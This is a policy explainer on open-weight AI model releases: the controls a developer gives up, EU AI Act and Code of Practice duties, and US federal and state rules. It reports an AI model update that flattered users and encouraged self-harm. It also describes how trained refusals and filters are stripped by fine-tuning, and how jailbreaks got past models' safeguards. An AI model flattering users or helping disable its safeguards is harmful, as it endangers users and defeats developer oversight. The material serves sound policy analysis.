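# Open-weight release of large AI models and the obligations of their developers

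## What is an open-weight release, and what does the developer give up?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download the weights and run the model with ordinary software, without asking the developer. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have all released models this way. Other developers, such as Anthropic with its Claude models, keep the weights to themselves and sell access. Regulators, companies and researchers disagree about how much testing should come before publication and who is responsible for the model afterwards, largely because nobody can take back published weights.

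### Weights, and where they sit

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in January 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active at any one step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing.

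Most people use AI through a hosted model. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an API (a channel by which one program uses another over the internet), and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. The weights stay on those servers. Nearly all of the developer's control over the model comes from handling every request and answer. When someone runs a downloaded model, the computation happens on a machine they choose, and the developer has no part in it.

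*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale. In order of increasing openness, a model may be closed to all outsiders, usable only through an app, available through an API, open to further training by customers on the developer's servers, released as downloadable weights, or released with its weights, training data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important break at the point where the weights become public. At the levels below that, the developer can still change the filters, cut off users or shut the model down.

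Open-weight models can be hard to run even though anyone can download them. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report on a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, gave the minimum as 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Many users of open-weight models therefore rent them from a hosting company. That company can apply a host's controls only to its own service, and a customer who dislikes them can switch to another host or download the weights.

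### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Companies and journalists often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Open source software comes with its source code, under a licence that puts few conditions on using or changing it. The closest equivalent for an AI model is its training code and training data, which someone would need to rebuild the model or find out what went into it, and most developers publish neither.

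Kimi K2.5 is a typical open-weight release. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry, the weights are available, the public code repository does not contain the training code, and the licence is a modified version of the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence. Meta released its Llama models under more restrictive conditions, with code for running them but not for training them. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research community, is unusual because its makers released the weights, data and code but restricted how people may use them.

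These differences matter a good deal to a researcher studying why a model behaves as it does. They matter much less for control, because someone who wants to run or alter a model needs only the weights. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts the publication of weights alone as an open release. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which itself publishes open-weight models.

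### The controls that go

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable models, lists what a model's host can do: watch usage, cap the rate of requests, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy, though some losses are more complete than others.

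The developer first loses the ability to monitor how the model is used. If a customer spends a weekend asking for pieces of malware, a host can see the pattern in its logs, but a developer gets no logs from a copy running on someone else's machine. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could instead track the altered versions people post publicly, or look at abuse of comparable hosted models and assume that downloaded copies attract the same kind. They also suggest putting a traceable mark into the weights, although further training may remove it. They acknowledge that these methods leave most of the monitoring gap open.

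A host can check who its customers are, monitor how they use the model, and close the accounts of those it finds misusing it. The developer cannot monitor a private copy, and the person running it has no account to close. The developer can still prohibit misuse in the licence, but enforcing it is slow, requires lawyers, and works only against people the developer can find.

Safeguards against harmful requests sit in two places. Many hosts run separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, and responsible companies may well use them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. The other safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. This comes with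 the weights, but it can be altered by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which usually takes far less computation than the original training. A small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken them by accident. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

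Releasing a model's weights weakens the developer's ability to patch it. When a host repairs a fault, every user gets the repair with their next request. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A company that built its product on the old version keeps the old faults until it updates, and if many products use the same few models, they can all fail in the same way.

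The control that a developer loses most completely by releasing a model's weights is the ability to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way. OpenAI published that open-weight model in August 2025, and people download it more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting platform can delete its copy of a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes is a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

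Hosted models can be misused too. Users still get them to produce answers they should refuse, and customers have used closed developers' fine-tuning services to remove safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up controls that were already imperfect. It also gives up the ability to fix a flaw for every user once it finds one, which matters more than how well the controls work on any particular day.

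### A decision that runs one way

A company can open a closed model whenever it likes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the open-weight release of a version of a model that had until then been closed. A company cannot reverse such a release. It can stop offering the model and keep the next one closed, but existing copies will keep working. Publishing the weights therefore gives up the option of keeping the model closed. Waiting preserves both options, but it also delays everyone who would have made good use of the model.

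In a staged release, the developer opens access gradually to learn about the model before taking the irreversible step of releasing its weights. For example, vetted testers may get access first, then the public through a hosted service. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms while it did so. A leak can cut this process short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

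In a recent case, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more hardening. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, present this as a properly staged release, in which vetted security partners got access first, then a wider group, and the weights followed once the evaluations were complete. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards more often than not. They have an interest in the comparison because they work at Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models and had given its own model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, only a limited release. But if they are right, a developer that kept the model on its own servers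 could have tightened its filters the same day. Z.ai can publish a sturdier version, but anyone who has the first one can keep using it.

### From Moonshot to the programmer

Several companies often stand between a model's original developer and the person who uses it. Most of these companies can be identified for Kimi K2.5.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 and is its original developer. The hosting platform is Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page there shows a download count of 5.35 million. Fireworks AI is a host in the other sense, a company that runs models on its servers for paying customers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi through Fireworks. It is the downstream modifier, a company that alters someone else's published model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team compared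 possible base models, picked Kimi K2.5, trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning (training in which successful attempts earn a reward) on tasks like those that Cursor's customers set.

The resulting model, Composer 2, is a derivative, which means it was made by altering published weights. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computation behind it came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. A software firm that uses Composer 2 in its work is a deployer, and the programmer using it is the end user.

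That programmer at first had no way of knowing where the model came from. Cursor's launch announcement in March 2026 did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat reported that the connection became public when a developer routed the tool's traffic through a program on his own computer and saw the model's name in it. Moonshot then publicly congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

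A contract therefore covered this derivative, but someone who downloads the same weights can fine-tune them at home without Moonshot ever knowing. Even when every party is known, it may be hard to say who is responsible for what. If Composer 2 proved able to do something dangerous, the ability might come from Moonshot's training, Cursor's, or both together. Casper and colleagues cite these long supply chains as one reason accountability for open-weight models is hard to settle.

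### What the public gets, and how to count the risk

Publishing weights has considerable benefits. Outsiders can check the developer's claims and look for faults it missed. Some safety research, such as work on what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, requires the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 gave independent researchers the weights of a model close to the best of its time. A hospital or law firm can run a model on its own premises and keep its records there. Speakers of a language too small to interest a large company can fine-tune a model for it, and network defenders can adapt one to their own systems. Open weights also let small firms build on work they could never have paid for, which increases competition and reduces dependence on a few suppliers. Most of these benefits grow if the developer also shares its data, code and documentation.

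These benefits must be weighed against the danger of misuse, which is usually measured by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if a web search turns up the same explanation. The comparison is sensible, but it depends heavily on the baseline, and Zhang notes that a baseline everyone accepts is often hard to establish. Another weakness is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each raise the risk of some harm by 2 per cent over the level just before, each increase looks acceptable, but the risk ends up about 22 per cent higher than at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation, which becomes more pressing as open-weight models draw closer to the best closed ones.

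Laws and company policies on open weights therefore have to settle what a developer must do before it publishes, while it can still decide not to, and what it owes afterwards, when it can warn people and offer a better version but cannot recall the old one. They also have to settle which of these duties belong to the original developer and which to those who host, modify or use the model.

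## What does EU law require before the weights of a very large model are published?

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, one that can handle many kinds of task, to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and guard the weights against theft. Publishing the weights under an open licence can exempt a developer from some of the documentation, but never from the testing. The legal duties before release of a very large model are therefore nearly the same whether it is open or closed.

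These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's FAQ.

Three documents set out the requirements in detail. The first is the Act itself, which is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The third is a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers a recognised way to comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the groups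 that drafted it, covers the most capable models.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that simplified parts of the Act, changed little of this. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text consolidated to 27 July 2026, shows no change to the basic duties or the open-source exemption. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the same computing threshold as before. The Omnibus did change who judges whether a code of practice is adequate. The Commission now does so after consulting the board of member states, whereas previously its AI Office and the board did so together.

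### Who owes the duties

The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The definition covers models supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to a public repository has placed it on the market, and the developer, not the company that runs the repository, is the provider. So when Moonshot AI put Kimi K2.5 on Hugging Face, any duties fell on Moonshot.

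A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the model's provider by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider.

A model is "placed on the market" when it first becomes available in the EU by any route, including a hosted service. If a developer sells API access in March and publishes the weights in June, it placed the model on the market in March, and most of the steps described below are due then.

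The guidelines also suggest a lower limit for what counts as a general-purpose model. Its training should have taken more than 10^23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), which is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion weights on a large body of data. The model should also be able to produce text or speech, or make images or video from text. The limit is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

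### What the open-source exemption lifts

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting notices in which rights holders reserve their works. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, using an official template. The Commission issued that template on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

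The developer of a model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of these duties, unless the Act classes the model as having systemic risk, its term for the most capable models.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | No | Yes |
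| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The European Commission keeps the two copyright-related duties in place because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used to train it, or whether the developer respected anyone's rights in that data.

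For a model to qualify as "free and open-source" under the Act, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. The developer need not publish the training data or training code. An open-weight model can therefore qualify even if a software engineer would not call it open source.

Many developers may get the licence wrong. It must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, including in altered form. By the Commission's examples, a licence fails if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or adds conditions once a product passes a certain number of users. A developer may ask for credit, or require that altered versions go out on the same terms. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or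 fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A company that adds clauses to a standard licence, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K2.5, has to check each one against these rules.

Charging for the model also ends the exemption, and the Commission interprets "charging" broadly. Charging includes letting academics use the model free while companies pay, and offering the model only on the provider's own site, with advertisements. Requiring personal data in return for access usually counts too, unless the provider uses the data solely to keep the model secure. The provider can sell optional support or a premium version with more features without losing the exemption, as long as the free model stays fully usable.

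### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes weights, architecture and instructions has already provided much of the transparency that the paperwork is meant to secure. The second reason supports an exemption from documentation, but not from safety testing. Someone who downloads a model can see how many layers it has, but not whether the developer checked if it could help with biological weapons, or what the check found.

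The Act is also stricter than that logic requires. The exemption never covered the safety duties in Article 55, so the drafters could have let open models with systemic risk keep their relief from paperwork. Instead, they made these models subject to the full set of duties. The exemption therefore helps developers of small and mid-sized models but not those at the frontier. Constantin (2026) made this point in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, when Meta had not yet decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

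### Working out the 10^25 threshold

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are hard to measure, the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

For a dense language model, in which every weight takes part in processing every piece of text, the European Commission gives a standard approximation:

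C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the weight should change takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

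Many newer open-weight models use only some of their weights for each token. The Commission's guidelines give no shortcut for estimating the training compute of these models, but their general method counts the operations actually performed in training, which suggests counting only the active weights. A model with 42 billion active weights uses about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per training token, so it reaches the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 could train on about 52 trillion tokens before crossing the threshold if only its 32 billion active weights are counted, but only 1.6 trillion if all 1.04 trillion weights are counted.

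A provider can also estimate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines give an example using Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The provider may use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent.

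The main training run is only part of the total. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Later fine-tuning counts. So does generating artificial training data, unless that data is public, and the samples the developer threw away count along with those it kept. If the developer started from existing weights or merged several models, the computation behind those weights counts too. (A company that alters someone else's model becomes a provider only under a separate test, based on the size of the change.)

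These additions can push a model over the threshold. If a developer trains the 42-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 7.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold of 10^25. If fine-tuning and data generation add another third, the total is just over it.

The total excludes computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training separate models that score the main model's answers. Most importantly, when a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation, the total excludes the computation used to train the stronger model. A distilled model can therefore gain considerable ability from the stronger model and still fall well below the threshold.

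### When the arithmetic gives the wrong answer

Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy". The threshold can cover models that are no longer remarkable and miss dangerous ones.

The safety chapter's drafters worried mainly that the Code would cover too many providers. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They thought the 10^25 threshold may have been suitable when it applied to a handful of models, but doubted that it would stay so. Newer models have long overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but it is still well above the threshold.

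A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Because the standard for "most advanced" rises over time, this argument should become easier each year for a model of a given size. A provider cannot use good safeguards to argue that its model presents no systemic risk, since the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none.

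The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in that class. It applies criteria listed in an annex to the Act, and can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

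Late designation works poorly for open weights. The Commission may notice an unexpectedly capable model only after people have started using it. By then, a provider that has published the weights can still run the missing tests but can no longer withhold the model.

### From notification to the decision to release

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers book computing capacity well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notice must give the estimate and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the cumulative total.

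This early start does not fit neatly with Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But Article 52 clearly imposes the duty to notify as soon as the provider knows the model will qualify.

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also protect the model and its infrastructure from attack and report serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues turn these duties into a timetable for companies that sign the Code.

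A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, a standing document on how it judges and handles risk. For the main risks, it must set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each. For example, a tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

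During training the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. Before release it must carry out a full assessment. Four risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of human control over the model

The company adds any other systemic risks it identifies. For each risk, it works out how harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

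The tests must try to draw out everything the model can do. Testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. A company can skip this only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

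The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and failures in the safeguards. If they are not, it must not release the model. It has to add safeguards or restrict the release, and then repeat the assessment.

The results go into a model report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that judgement wrong. It must describe the evaluations in detail and include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

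None of these steps gives the AI Office a veto. The company decides whether to release the model, and its report is due only by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, with a shorter version in the meantime. That three-week delay matters little for a hosted model, but published weights can't be recalled, so the AI Office may read the full evidence three weeks after the last chance to stop the release.

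### What changes when the weights will be public

The Code has no separate procedure for open-weight models. Its most important demand on them is that safeguards be robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Samwald and colleagues do not spell out the considerable consequences of this requirement.

A model may pass the risk assessment if its developer hosts it but fail if the developer publishes the weights. For example, a model might be able to give useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. A company that hosts this model can reasonably argue that its filters, its monitoring of customers and the model's trained refusals together make the risk acceptable. Once the weights are public, the company cannot rely on any of these. It has to justify the release by what the model can do without safeguards, or by safeguards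 that survive deliberate alteration of the model, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

When testing a model, evaluators must, under the Code, draw out its abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, so a developer planning to publish them would have to fine-tune it as part of testing. That comes close to requiring a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer trains its own model towards misuse to see how dangerous others could make it. The Code does not use that name or say how much effort such a test should involve.

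The Code lists staged release as one possible safeguard, for example by limiting a hosted model to vetted users or holding back the weights at first. Signatories can choose other measures, so the Code does not require staged release.

The Code leaves a gap when a company completes its full assessment before a hosted launch and months later wants to publish the weights of the same model. The Code requires an updated report when the ways people can use a model change materially, and its list of risk sources includes both the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards, so publishing the weights surely qualifies. But the company must complete the update before publication only if a "deliberate change to a model" triggers it, and the company might argue that it has changed access to the model, not the model itself. That reading would defeat the purpose of assessing risk before release,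 and under the Code signatories should interpret its terms in light of that purpose. Still, the wording could be clearer, because publishing the weights cannot be undone.

Security is the only part of the Code with an explicit end point for open weights: the duty ends once the weights are available for download. Until then, a signatory must protect them against outside attackers and its own staff. It must at least plan for an attack by a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The measures include encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every copy. Security matters for open-weight developers too, because a theft during testing would publish the model before anyone had decided it was safe.

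The security duty also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. This is partly reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But every strong open release can therefore remove the security duty from less capable closed models at other companies, and the Code gives no measure for deciding which of two models is less capable.

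### Complying without signing the Code

The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list. Several leading publishers of open weights must therefore show in some other way that they meet whatever duties apply to their models.

The Act allows a provider not to sign the Code, but the provider must then demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission expects it to report what it has done and explain why that is enough. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the provider's own measures with those in the Code, so a company that refuses to sign will probably still have to address the Code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access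 to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. Signatories have a further small advantage because the Commission may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance either. Its text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code is a temporary tool until formal European standards exist. A provider that follows those standards will be legally presumed to have met the duties they cover.

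## What do US federal and state rules require before publication?

No US federal law requires a developer to test a large AI model before publishing its weights. The White House has set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, but it reportedly excludes open-weight ones. The binding duties come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release one, and the largest of these developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. Neither state's law lets officials stop a release.

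### A voluntary review built around hacking

A 2023 order by President Biden required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their safety tests to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The present policy grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

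President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

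The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to those partners, so public release would be later still. News reports usually describe the 30 days only as coming before public release.

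An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. An essay in Lawfare says that calls from technology leaders, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, reportedly derailed that draft, and that one concern was that a voluntary review might become a licensing system. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models, which surely includes posting weights online.

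The NSA decides which models count, but the order does not name one agency to test each model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials from several parts of the administration would take part. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The June order gives Commerce only a consulting role.

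The benchmark in the order also covers only cyber capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never reach the American threshold.

### What people say about open weights

The order does not mention open weights. The framework apparently does, but the White House has not published it since finishing it in early August. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended a briefing there on 4 August. Companies had commented on a draft, but a second *Scoop* from Axios (2026), published in September, reported that attendees could not scan or photograph the final document and were essentially relying on memory.

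Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models that are both state-of-the-art and a national security risk, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. They added that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) likewise cites three people who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) confirmed the exemption but reported that officials were considering whether to end it.

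These anonymous accounts agree closely, but the public cannot check them against the document. The government could also change the definition without telling anyone outside the process. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who may see the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

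The reasons for the exemption are partly guesswork too. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. That reason may not last. Ten days after the briefing, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose weights it delayed publishing because of the model's hacking abilities. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered another explanation, that the administration seems more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models* describes an industry campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models, and argues that opposing a ban is no reason to exempt open models from risk reduction.

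There is no obvious practical obstacle to including open-weight models in the framework. During a review, it reportedly requires limits on employees' access to the model, a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses the model. A developer could meet these conditions before publishing the weights, because they are still secret then.

Defining coverage by whether a model is closed also creates a problem, because the review takes place before release, when every model is closed. Whether the framework applies must therefore depend on the developer's plans. A company that intends to publish its weights immediately can skip the review. If it takes the more cautious course of launching the same model as a hosted service first, the model might well be covered. If it then publishes the weights some months later, the framework seems to require no second review. The exemption therefore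 slightly favors companies that publish their weights immediately, even though publication is irreversible.

### How voluntary is it?

Critics doubt that a company can really decline the review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules, calls it "not-so 'voluntary'". The main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026 the company released the model to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned a general launch. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and concludes that the government now effectively runs a licensing system.

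The conclusion goes further than one case can support, but the pressure was real. OpenAI made its decision two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials could put the same informal pressure on a company about to publish weights, regardless of how the framework treats open models, but they would have to do so before publication.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the White House obtained another set of promises in September, when six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories included Meta, a major publisher of open weights, and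 the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

### How Commerce took two models off the market

The government took its strongest action so far outside the framework. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable 5 had launched only three days earlier (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*).

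The department was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the risks no different from those of models already on sale. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the letter in which the department lifted the directive on 30 June. The models returned the next day.

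It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it, according to an article in Lawfare. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an earlier legal memorandum, had already named the export rules among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI without new legislation. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules within the Commerce Department, has also controlled exports of encryption software for decades, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out.

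But the legal basis was doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, never its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the regulations a "strained fit", arguing that these answers do not exist when the customer gets access and that the bureau itself has said potential access is not a release of technology.

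### Can export controls reach published weights?

The export rules seem at first to fit open weights better than they fit a hosted model such as Claude. When someone in Brazil downloads a model from an American server, the developer has sent the technology itself abroad, so there is no need to decide whether an answer in a chat window counts as an export.

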